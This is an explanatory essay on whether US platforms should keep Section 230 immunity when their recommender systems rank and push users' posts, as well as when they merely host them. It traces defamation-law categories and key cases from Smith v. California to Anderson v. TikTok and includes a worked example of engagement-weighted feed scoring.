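# Liability for Hosting Content and Liability for Recommending It

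## Hosts, distributors, publishers and recommender systems

Platform liability is the body of law on when an online platform is legally responsible for harm that its users' posts cause. A platform is any online service that carries material posted by its users, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X, a review site or a discussion board. Every platform hosts posts by storing them and making them available to anyone who requests them. Most large platforms also recommend posts, using software that selects and ranks them and shows them to people who did not ask for them.

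In the United States, Section 230 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. The European Union also exempts hosts from liability if they meet certain conditions. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a website showed much the same page to every visitor. Facebook introduced its personalised, ranked feed only in 2009, according to *Shoot the Messenger*, a Note in the *Cardozo Law Review*. Lawsuits and bills have since addressed whether a platform that recommends a post should keep the protection it has for storing it, or take on duties closer to those of a newspaper that prints a reader's letter.

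### Publishers, distributors and conduits

Both sides of that dispute argue in terms that judges developed for printed material. The terms come from defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and they classify those who pass on someone else's words by how much control they have over those words.

A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses and edits what it prints, and the law treats it as if it had made the statements itself. If a newspaper prints a reader's letter accusing a shopkeeper of theft, the shopkeeper can sue the newspaper as well as the reader. Modern American law also requires some fault by the newspaper, at least carelessness about the truth, but the newspaper cannot defend itself by saying that nobody warned it about the letter.

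A distributor, such as a bookshop, library or newsstand, passes on finished works in bulk. It is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a work was defamatory. A conduit, such as a telephone company, carries messages without looking at them and is almost never liable for what its customers say.

The bookshop's lighter burden has a constitutional basis, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to have an obscene book in a place that sold books, and the state courts did not require proof that the seller knew what the book contained. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a bookseller who had been sentenced to jail for one such book. Justice William Brennan accepted that the Constitution does not protect obscene books and that a state may punish people for selling them. But he reasoned that a seller who risks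 jail for books he has not read will stock only those he has read. Quoting an old New Zealand judgment, he wrote that expecting a seller to read everything would demand "so near an approach to omniscience". He warned that "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden", because lawful books would disappear from the shelves along with unlawful ones.

The city had compared its ordinance with food laws, which punish grocers for selling tainted food even if they did not know it was tainted. Brennan answered that the Constitution protects the circulation of books but does not stop a state from making grocers overcautious about food. Lawyers call the loss of lawful speech through fear of the law a chilling effect, and almost every argument for protecting platforms from liability is a version of Brennan's.

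In *Smith*, the Court declined to decide how much a bookseller must know, or whether a state could ever require one to investigate further. Justice Hugo Black, who agreed with the result, thought the knowledge requirement was a weak protection. He argued that prosecutors could easily meet it, and that even a bookseller who knows what is in a book can be frightened out of selling it.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

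In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a federal district court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service, was a distributor. CompuServe sold its subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. One forum, the Journalism Forum, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcasting that an outside firm wrote. The makers of a rival product, Skuttlebut, sued after Rumorville described their venture as a "new start-up scam". Rumorville's makers loaded each issue directly onto the system, where subscribers could read it at once, and the court found that CompuServe could no more check every publication for libel than a newsstand could. The plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements, so the judge ended the case against it without a trial.

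Four years later Prodigy, a competing platform with at least two million subscribers, lost on this point. An unidentified user of its Money Talk board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud" over a share offering. Securities regulators were investigating Stratton Oakmont, according to *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace*, published at the time by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The brokerage sued Prodigy for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher.

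Ain relied on how Prodigy ran its boards. The company had content guidelines, software that screened every posting for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete a note and send its author a ready-made explanation. It had also promoted itself as a family service and likened itself to a newspaper. Prodigy argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day by hand and that the case should wait for a fuller record. Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally have the same status as bookshops and libraries, but found that Prodigy had lost that status through its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". As Kovaka (1995) told media lawyers the following month in *Prodigy Held "Publisher" of Anonymous Bulletin Board Postings*, the ruling put Prodigy in the same position as if it had originated the postings.

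Together, the rulings gave platforms a reason to leave abusive posts up. If two platforms each receive ten libellous posts in a day, and one deletes eight while the other deletes none, then on Ain's reasoning the first is liable as a publisher for the two it missed. The second, as a distributor, is liable for none of the ten unless it knew or had reason to know about them. Ain anticipated this objection and wrote that if customers wanted a family-friendly service, the market would compensate a platform for the added legal risk.

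His answer wrongly assumed that platforms fell into two camps. According to Editor & Publisher's *Prodigy To Appeal State Court Decision*, a lawyer for the American newspaper trade association warned members, who ran dozens of boards themselves, that most if not all platforms used tools like Prodigy's. CompuServe also had some control over content, although later summaries, including *Shoot the Messenger*, describe it as hands-off. It had hired a company to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control" the Journalism Forum according to CompuServe's own standards, and it had kept the right to remove text. It differed from Prodigy largely because a contractor ran the forum and nobody had a chance to read Rumorville before it went out.

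No higher court reviewed Ain's ruling. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in October 1995, and as part of the settlement Prodigy said it was sorry if the postings had done harm (RCFP, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995). By then Congress had taken up the problem.

### What Section 230 provides

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, objected to a rule that punished platforms for trying to moderate content. Section 230 began as their Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act of 1995, according to *Section 230* (2019) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supports the law. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4, and it became law in February 1996 as a small part of a large telecommunications act.

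Cox and Wyden wanted platforms to remove offensive material without fear of being sued for what they missed, and they wanted new companies to grow without liability for their users' words. The aims that Congress wrote into *47 USCS § 230* include removing "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies". Protecting a platform that deletes abuse serves both aims, but protecting one that promotes abuse serves only the second, because it does nothing to encourage the platform to remove the abuse.

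The central provision, subsection (c)(1), is a single sentence. It forbids courts to let a platform "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The Congressional Research Service, in *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), breaks it into three conditions that a platform must meet to defeat a claim:

- The platform provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a phrase that courts have stretched to cover websites, search engines and broadband companies.
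- The claim would hold the platform liable as a publisher or speaker.
- The information at issue came from someone else.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a platform that in good faith restricts access to material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Platforms invoke (c)(1) far more often, partly because many courts have held that it covers decisions to remove posts as well as decisions to leave them up. Courts have read (c)(1) broadly since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first federal appeals ruling on its scope. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and a platform is still responsible for its own (first-party) speech.

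Neither subsection mentions recommending, so lawyers look to the definitions. In the 2017 edition of the U.S. Code, subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. Because of the words "in part", a platform that helps to develop an unlawful post becomes a content provider for that post and can no longer argue that it came entirely from someone else. Courts apply this definition through the material contribution test, in which they ask whether the platform helped to make the content unlawful. The definition does not specify whether choosing an audience for a post can count as developing it, so judges have to decide.

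Subsection (f)(4) is the strongest textual point for platforms. It defines an "access software provider", one of the businesses that count as an interactive computer service, to include those whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate content". Congress wrote those verbs in 1996, and they describe a fair part of what a modern feed does. But they only define who may claim protection. A company that qualifies under (f)(4) can still fail one of the other two conditions, because the claim concerns something other than publishing or because the words were partly its own.

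### How a recommender system ranks posts

A recommender system is software that recommends content, and today it consists mostly of machine learning. Some systems rely on what users have asked for. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Instagram's feed, which favours accounts the user follows, and contrasts it with TikTok's For You page, which doesn't require users to follow anyone and adjusts to what each person watches.

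X has published more of its recommender system than most platforms have. On 13 August 2026 it released a large update to the code behind its For You feed (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool...*). The release included the filters and the model's configuration, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It also included the working weights, the numbers that set how much each kind of user reaction counts (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The system works in four stages.

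**Gathering candidates.** No system can examine every post each time someone opens the app, so the first stage selects a smaller set. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from strangers, which a search model picks from a worldwide pool. The model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and looks for posts whose numbers closely match the user's. The result is a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough of the August code.

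A second model then estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of about sixty actions on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. In its January 2026 documentation, X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The prediction model learns from users' behaviour which posts resemble those that similar users have reacted to.

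**Scoring.** The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose that, in a simple form of engagement ranking, a platform counts only three actions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a share. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Share (weight 5) | Score |
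|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.54 |

Post B ranks first even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like post A, because the viewer is four times as likely to reply to post B and replies carry the heaviest weight. If the platform gave all three actions a weight of 1, post A would rank first, by 0.12 to 0.10, with no change in the posts, the viewer or the predictions. People at the platform choose the weights that are applied to the machine-learned probabilities.

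Platforms can also use negative weights. If this platform gave reports a weight of −100, and the model estimated a 0.004 chance that the viewer would report post B, post B's score would fall by 0.40 to 0.14, below post A's.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X's August code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. Antipov's headline put a copied link at forty times the value of a like, and other readers calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. But each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, so these ratios are misleading if read as exchange rates between actions people have already taken. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a very large weight to affect the score.

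The weights also change. When Twitter (now X) first published its code in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to a reading relayed in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that platforms adjust such numbers frequently, and Twitter had already changed its file once since publishing it. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that by early December 2026 the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and the weight on a like was 0.708. X had also written code to remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public files that the change was live. Anyone who wants to prove why a post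 reached a particular person therefore needs the weights from the day it did.

After calculating the sum, X's code re-ranks the posts. It reduces the score of each further post by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent. It also multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. If post B came from a stranger and post A from a friend, post B would drop to 0.405 and still rank above post A. Another step spreads out posts that resemble one another, and another can lift a post by a little-known author into the middle of the feed. X then applies a separate set of rules on whether a post may appear at all. These rules are stricter for strangers' posts, with 26 checks that do not apply to authors the viewer follows, on the ground that a mistaken block does less damage when the viewer never asked for the post. Of the fifty posts that survive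 ranking, about 35 reach the screen.

### One false post, shown in four ways

Suppose a user posts a message naming the owner of a local restaurant and falsely saying that she launders money for a drug gang, and her customers start cancelling. The user is liable to her for defamation whatever the platform does. The platform's part in the harm depends on how the message reached its readers.

(a) The platform stores the message on the author's page, and people see it only if they go there. The platform is in roughly the position CompuServe was in with Rumorville. As a distributor, it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the accusation, and Section 230 bars claims that treat it as the publisher.

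(b) *Found by search.* A customer searches the platform for the restaurant's name, and the accusation comes up first. Software has now selected this post and ranked it, the kind of work subsection (f)(4) describes. But the customer asked about the restaurant, and any search tool has to put some result first.

(c) *Pushed into strangers' feeds.* The recommender system shows the message to thousands of people who do not follow its author and have never heard of the restaurant. This is post B in the worked example. Few people click "like" on such an accusation, but many reply, some to condemn the owner and others to ask whether it is true or to defend her. The formula includes the chance of a reply but not the reason for it, so a predicted reply in her defence raises the post's score as much as a predicted insult does.

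(d) *Boosted for payment.* A rival restaurant pays the platform to show the message to 20,000 people who live nearby. The rival picks the audience, and the platform delivers the message whether or not its own ranking would have favoured it. The words come from someone else, as Section 230 immunity requires. The closest precedent from print publishing is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court's leading libel case, in which a city official sued the newspaper as publisher over an advertisement that others had written and paid for.

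## The case for treating recommendation as part of publishing

If the restaurant owner sued the platform that pushed the false accusation into strangers' feeds, she would lose in most of the federal appeals courts that have faced this kind of claim, just as she would if the platform had only stored the post on its author's page. Newspapers have always decided which letters to print, which to put on the front page and which editions should carry them, and those choices are a large part of what a publisher does. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of a user's words, so it also bars lawsuits that blame the platform for choosing, placing or targeting those words.

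The federal appeals courts for the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits have accepted this reasoning. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Meta and Google have their headquarters. Each circuit's rulings bind only the federal courts in its own states. The Third Circuit rejected the reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), on the theory that a recommendation is the platform's own speech.

### The Barnes test

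The Ninth Circuit decides these cases with a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which a woman sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. The test restates the three conditions of subsection (c)(1). Platforms almost always meet the first condition because they provide an interactive computer service, so the dispute is nearly always over whether the claim treats the platform as a publisher and who provided the information.

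To decide whether a claim treats a platform as a publisher, judges ask what duty the platform allegedly broke and what it would have had to do to comply, whatever the claim is called. If it would have had to review, edit or remove users' posts, Section 230 bars the claim. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit let stand a Santa Monica ordinance that penalised Airbnb and a rival for handling bookings of unlicensed holiday lets, because the ordinance regulated the bookings and did not dictate what the listings said.

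To decide who provided the information, judges apply the material contribution test, which the Ninth Circuit set out in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. As Judge Dorothy Nelson explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* (2019), Roommates.com made subscribers state their sex, sexual orientation and family status through drop-down menus, and it built its search function around the answers. The site therefore helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content and lost its protection for that content. It kept its protection for whatever people typed into an open box for "Additional Comments". Judges call a feature like the open box a neutral tool, meaning that users can put it to lawful or unlawful use and the platform doesn't steer them towards the unlawful use.

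The accusation against the restaurant owner is unlawful because it is false and damaging, and its author made it so. A recommender system that shows it to 20,000 strangers makes the damage much worse but does not make the accusation any more false. Under the material contribution test, the platform therefore keeps its protection. It would be more likely to lose that protection if it used a form to ask reviewers what crime a business owner had committed.

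### Doe 1 v. Meta

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, decided on 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied the test to allegations about genocide. The plaintiffs are Rohingya, members of a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar, who lost their homes in attacks by soldiers and civilians. They sued Meta for at least $150 billion on behalf of a proposed class, mainly for product liability and negligence. The trial court had dismissed the suit because they filed too late. The appeals judges did not decide whether the suit was late and instead dismissed it under Section 230, taking the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

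According to the complaint, Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011 and gained tens of millions of users through Meta's arrangement for phone companies to sell handsets with the app already loaded. Users could post in Burmese but could report posts only in English, and Meta had too few competent moderators for the country's posts. In 2009, Facebook had introduced a ranking algorithm that favoured posts with high engagement. Hateful posts drew the most engagement, and the resulting likes, comments and notifications, which the plaintiffs called "social rewards", taught users to write more such posts.

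Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, illustrated the theory with a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists. The conspiracy story attracts angry comments and approving shares, so the algorithm shows it to more people, who also react to it. The user notices and stops posting recipes. The same effect lifted post B above post A in the worked example, but here it also influences what the user chooses to post.

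Everyone agreed that Meta provided an interactive computer service. On the question of publishing, the plaintiffs argued that their complaint was about Facebook's design, which they said had three defects: it rewarded extreme posts, amplified them, and gave Burmese speakers no way to report them. Nelson considered the first two together because the algorithm boosts posts that people react to, and people react to the posts it boosts. Both depended on what users had written, because without the hateful posts there would have been nothing harmful to reward or amplify. Under the circuit's earlier rulings, he wrote, "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even if the user never asked for the content. He contrasted the case with one about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, a danger that did not depend on anyone's post.

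The argument about the lack of a Burmese reporting tool might have fared better, because the Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2025, in a case against Twitter, that Section 230 does not bar some claims about reporting systems. But the plaintiffs' lawyers mentioned the English-only tool just once in their opening brief and did not defend the argument in their reply, so the judges treated it as abandoned.

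Nelson found that Facebook had not provided the information itself, because it had not materially contributed to the posts. Facebook gave people something like a blank box, did not tell them to write about the Rohingya and, on the facts alleged, did not treat anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The algorithm in *Dyroff* used machine learning and was more closely tailored to each user, and it had not counted as a material contribution, so Facebook's cruder one could not either.

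That reasoning depends on the algorithm being neutral, which it was in the sense that it applied one formula to every post. The plaintiffs complained that Meta had chosen a formula that predictably favoured hatred, and had adjusted it to keep people on the site and looking at advertisements. The material contribution test does not address that complaint, because it concerns who made the post unlawful. A platform can be indifferent to the content of posts and still know which kind its formula will spread.

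All three judges thought the circuit's precedents read Section 230 too broadly, but a three-judge panel must follow them. The plaintiffs asked in May 2026 for a rehearing before eleven judges, who could overturn the precedents, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed the request. Another panel of the court still cited the decision as authority on 3 November 2026.

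### The earlier rulings on recommendations

The Second Circuit gave the fullest defence of this position in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019). Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, and relatives of those who died, sued Facebook under American anti-terrorism law. They alleged that Hamas members openly kept pages on the site against its rules, and that its algorithms put their posts in the attackers' newsfeeds. In one attack, a Hamas operative drove into a crowd at a Jerusalem train station and killed a three-month-old baby, after posts had encouraged such attacks. The complaint linked no particular post to the man who killed Taylor Force, the student whose family gave the case its name.

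Judge Christopher Droney, writing for himself and one colleague, started from the dictionary definition of a publisher as "one that makes public". He found nothing in that definition, the statute or earlier cases to exclude a company that matches material to a reader's interests. He also argued that matching is an unavoidable result of publishing. A website that puts an article on its homepage recommends it more strongly than one that files it three clicks away. Platforms have long chosen what to show people according to their location and language, and have created chat forums for lovers of classic cars. If platforms lost their immunity for matching, he reasoned, any website that organised its users' posts could lose it too.

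Facebook's algorithms may do this far better than a homepage editor, but Droney thought it would turn the statute "upside down" to strip publishers of protection once they became "especially adept" at publishing. He also rejected the argument that software, not a person, was making the choices. Congress had passed the law to promote the development of the internet, and he saw no sign that it meant to discourage automation.

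The plaintiffs also suggested that the algorithms were "designed to radicalize". They had not put this in their complaint and barely developed it on appeal, so the judges refused to consider it. *Force* settled for the Second Circuit that ordinary interest-matching is publishing, but it did not address a platform that sets out to promote a particular kind of unlawful material.

*Dyroff* followed three weeks later. Wesley Greer was addicted to opioids. He posted in a heroin group on Experience Project, a site where people shared experiences anonymously, to ask where he could buy the drug. The site emailed him when a dealer posted in the same group. Greer bought heroin from the dealer and died the next day because it contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site had created content of its own by recommending groups and sending alerts. Judge Dorothy Nelson disagreed and described both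 features as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others".

In *Dyroff*, Judge Nelson contrasted Experience Project with Backpage, which had an "escorts" section and, according to the plaintiffs in a Washington state case, posting requirements designed to help pimps advertise. Experience Project had no drugs section with such rules. Greer had also written the request for heroin himself, which made his case easier for the platform to defend than *Doe 1*, where the algorithm allegedly recommended hateful content to people who had not sought it. The *Doe 1* panel still applied *Dyroff*, because Nelson's sentence about tools applies whether or not people seek the recommendations.

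The Fourth Circuit joined the other two in February 2025. In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina, including the pastor, Clementa Pinckney (Fourth Circuit, 2025). Pinckney's daughter, known in court as M.P., was there. She sued Meta for strict product liability, negligence and negligent infliction of emotional distress, saying that Facebook's design had radicalised Roof (law professor Eric Goldman, *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*). The panel divided, and Judge Barbara Keenan answered that the claims attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). Meta (2025) pointed out to the Supreme Court that the Fourth Circuit had also found the complaint inadequate under South Carolina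 law, so M.P. needed to overturn two rulings to revive her case. The Court declined to hear it on 6 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025), which sets no precedent.

In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit extended Section 230's protection from recommending posts to matching people. Grindr is a dating app that matches nearby users and lets them message each other. A boy sued, alleging that the app had matched him with adult men who abused him. The court reasoned that Grindr could keep children and adults apart only by monitoring what its users posted, and held that Section 230 barred the claim.

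Section 230 still leaves room for some claims, as the Ninth Circuit showed in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, an unpublished decision of 3 November 2026 that does not bind later panels. The plaintiff, known as K.B., sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. Her claims failed where they blamed Meta for not banning traffickers and for algorithms that allegedly connected traffickers with vulnerable people. The judges added that *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on platforms' free-speech rights, had not overruled *Dyroff*. They also rejected her claim that Meta should have warned users about trafficking. A modelling website had lost its immunity on a similar claim in 2016, but it knew from an outside source that particular men were using it to find victims, and K.B. did not allege that Meta had such knowledge.

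The panel revived her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking. It relied on the Twitter ruling that the Rohingya plaintiffs had failed to use, and reasoned that Meta could improve its reporting system without necessarily monitoring users' posts.

That distinction makes sense, but the judges applied it inconsistently. K.B. also argued that Meta should have verified users' identity and age when they opened accounts. The panel held that Section 230 barred this claim because deciding who may post is part of deciding what to publish. But Meta could check a passport without reading any posts, much as Airbnb could check a licence without monitoring the wording of its listings.

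### The statute's text and its authors

The definitions in Section 230 also help the platforms. Subsection (f)(4) mentions software that can "pick" and "choose" content, and Congress would have had little reason to mention it if companies lost their protection by using it. That definition determines only who may claim immunity, but it makes it hard to argue that selecting material falls outside the activity Congress had in mind.

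Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in January 2023, in a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Wyden and Cox argued that modern recommender systems descend from the sorting and curating that platforms already did in 1996, and that Section 230 protects recommendations as it protects other ways of presenting users' material. The Court disposed of the case without ruling on Section 230. Judges tend to give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, since Congress voted only on the text. Wyden and Cox's account of what online services were doing when they wrote the law deserves more weight.

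Congress's findings offer weaker support for protecting a modern feed. Droney quoted them in Facebook's favour, including the finding that online services offer users "a great degree of control over the information that they receive". That description fits a filter that a parent installs better than a feed that infers a person's interests from what they watch.

### What would happen without the protection

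Goldman argued in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that people who want to separate hosting from recommending underrate how much of publishing is curation. Every decision to publish something gives it prominence over everything left out, and a publisher that printed a novel and left it in a warehouse would be doing only half its job. If Section 230 stopped covering choices about prominence, he wrote, it would protect only storage services such as Dropbox.

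The scoring formula from the worked example supports him. Once the platform gave predicted reports a negative weight, post B fell and post A moved to the top of the feed, although nothing about A had changed. If A then caused an injury, a plaintiff could say that the platform had recommended it, and the platform could truthfully reply that it had only demoted B. Positions in a list are relative, so a platform cannot demote spam or abuse without promoting whatever takes its place. A search engine has the same problem. Sorting posts by time would avoid predictions about the viewer, but it would favor the most frequent posters, including spammers.

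In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick recalls that people used to beg for recommendation software. In the 2000s they complained of information overload, and Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10 per cent. His main concern is the cost of litigation. Section 230 lets a platform end a suit at the start, when doing so is cheap. Masnick believes that most suits over recommendations would eventually fail under the First Amendment, so removing the protection would mostly add legal bills that Meta can pay but a small forum can't.

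There is some evidence that weak claims would fail even without Section 230. By October 2023 no suit accusing a platform of recommending terrorist material had succeeded, according to the Congressional Research Service, though Section 230 was one reason. The trial court in *Doe 1* had already dismissed the case as filed too late, and M.P.'s complaint also failed under state law. If so, the immunity matters most in strong cases, where it leaves an injured person with no remedy against the platform.

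Section 230 has also become a less reliable way for platforms to end a lawsuit early. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to...*, Electronic Frontier Foundation). The platform may now have to litigate the whole case before an appeals court will consider its Section 230 argument.

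All this shows that platforms need some protection for ranking, but not that every kind of ranking needs the same protection. A legislature could in principle protect search results and spam filters but not feeds built to maximise engagement.

### Matchmaking and marketing

Robert Katzmann, the Second Circuit's chief judge, dissented from most of *Force*. He asked readers to imagine an acquaintance who calls a writer, recommends another author and passes on her contact details, then calls again with more names. In a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*, Katzmann accepted that the caller might think of himself as a matchmaker, but could not see how that made him the publisher of the other authors' work. He thought Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events were little different, and Bloomberg reported his view that together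 they had an effect "greater than the sum of each suggestion". Judge Marsha Berzon of the Ninth Circuit has likewise compared recommender systems to "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter".

Droney replied that Section 230 wouldn't cover a man with a telephone because it covers only interactive computer services. That is true, but it doesn't address Katzmann's question of whether introducing people to one another is publishing at all. Goldman gave a better answer, that platforms connect users so they can write to one another and read each other's writing, which makes the connection a way of distributing content.

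Marketing is also closer to publishing than the objection suggests. Newspapers have long sold space to advertisers and tried to put their notices before likely buyers, and the city official in *New York Times v. Sullivan* sued the paper as the publisher of an advertisement. When the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that Section 230 protected Meta from a claim that it should have vetted scam advertisements on Facebook, it too treated running advertisements as publishing. The allegation in that case that is harder to fit this view was that Meta had sought out advertisers it knew were breaking its rules, which looks more like selling than editing.

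Goldman's answer works well for a feed of posts, where the software chooses among things that people wrote for others to read, but less well for Grindr, which chose among people based on their location. The closest equivalent in print is the lonely-hearts column, whose readers decided for themselves whom to write to.

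## The case for treating a recommendation as the platform's own speech

When a platform shows a post to someone who did not ask for it, it is in effect suggesting that the post is worth a look, which the post's author never did. Lawyers for people harmed by recommended material therefore argue that the suggestion is the platform's own speech and that Section 230 does not protect it, because the law covers only information "provided by another". If they are right, the restaurant owner still could not sue the platform for storing the accusation on its author's page, but she might be able to sue it for putting the accusation in thousands of strangers' feeds.

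### Katzmann's dissent in Force

In his partial dissent in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a Second Circuit case brought by victims of Hamas attacks, Judge Robert Katzmann argued that Facebook's suggestions conveyed its own message that it expected a particular user to like a particular post, group or person. He also argued that the suggestions built networks by introducing people who might otherwise never have met. He compared these introductions to those of a telephone caller who keeps passing on names.

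Facebook would lose its immunity if the suggestion were its own message, because Facebook would then have provided the information. It would also lose its immunity if introducing people were not publishing, because a claim about introductions would then not treat Facebook as a publisher, whoever provided the information. This second argument suited the plaintiffs in *Force*, who could not link a particular post to the man who killed Taylor Force. Facebook might have helped Hamas by connecting its members with sympathisers, whatever they then wrote to one another.

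One objection to the argument that a recommendation conveys Facebook's own message is that nobody at Facebook wrote one. Any arrangement of material also implies that some of it deserves attention first, and the majority in *Force* pointed out that this is true of a website's homepage. Katzmann's version of the argument relies on personalisation, because Facebook bases each suggestion on what it knows about one person, whereas a front page is the same for every reader.

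The argument is stronger when the platform writes something itself, as Experience Project did when it emailed Wesley Greer about the dealer's post. Judge Dorothy Nelson held in *Dyroff* that such notifications are "not content in and of themselves". That is hard to accept as a description of an email that the site composed and that gave Greer information. But the information was true and the wording was lawful, and the danger came from the dealer's post and drugs.

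### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You page showed her a video of the Blackout Challenge, which encouraged viewers to film themselves choking until they passed out. She tried it and died. Goldman (2024) noted in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that the challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. But Nylah's mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok on claims including strict product liability and negligence, alleging that it already knew its algorithm was showing the videos to children and that several had died.

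A federal trial judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the suit in 2022 under Section 230. On 27 August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived the claims about TikTok's recommendations. As Judge Patty Shwartz explained in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), the complaint described an algorithm that chose videos for each user by age, other demographic details, online activity and metadata. Her reasoning has five steps:

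1. A platform that decides which posts go into a feed, and in what order, is engaging in its own expression. Shwartz took this from *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on state laws that restrict content moderation.
2. TikTok's For You algorithm makes decisions of that kind.
3. What counts as a platform's own expression under the First Amendment is also its own speech under Section 230.
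4. Section 230 protects a platform only against claims over information that someone else provided.
5. Anderson's claims are over TikTok's recommendation of the video, so they are over TikTok's own speech.

She concluded that Section 230 does not bar them. Step 4 restates the statute, but critics can challenge each of the other steps.

### Whether every feed is expression

TikTok made it easy for Shwartz to treat its feed as expression by conceding that Anderson's complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable from those addressed" in *Moody*. Platforms have good reason to concede this, because a feed that counts as expression has constitutional protection against regulation. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* described an inverse relationship in which a platform that gains First Amendment protection loses Section 230 protection.

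Some feeds may not count as the platform's own speech. The majority in *Moody* declined to address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", and Shwartz accepted in a footnote that the answer may depend on whether a platform's own standards or preferences govern what the algorithm selects. Facebook's 2009 algorithm, as the Rohingya plaintiffs described it in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, promoted posts because people reacted to them, not because of the company's views. An algorithm like that may not be expressive, in which case *Anderson* would not help the plaintiffs.

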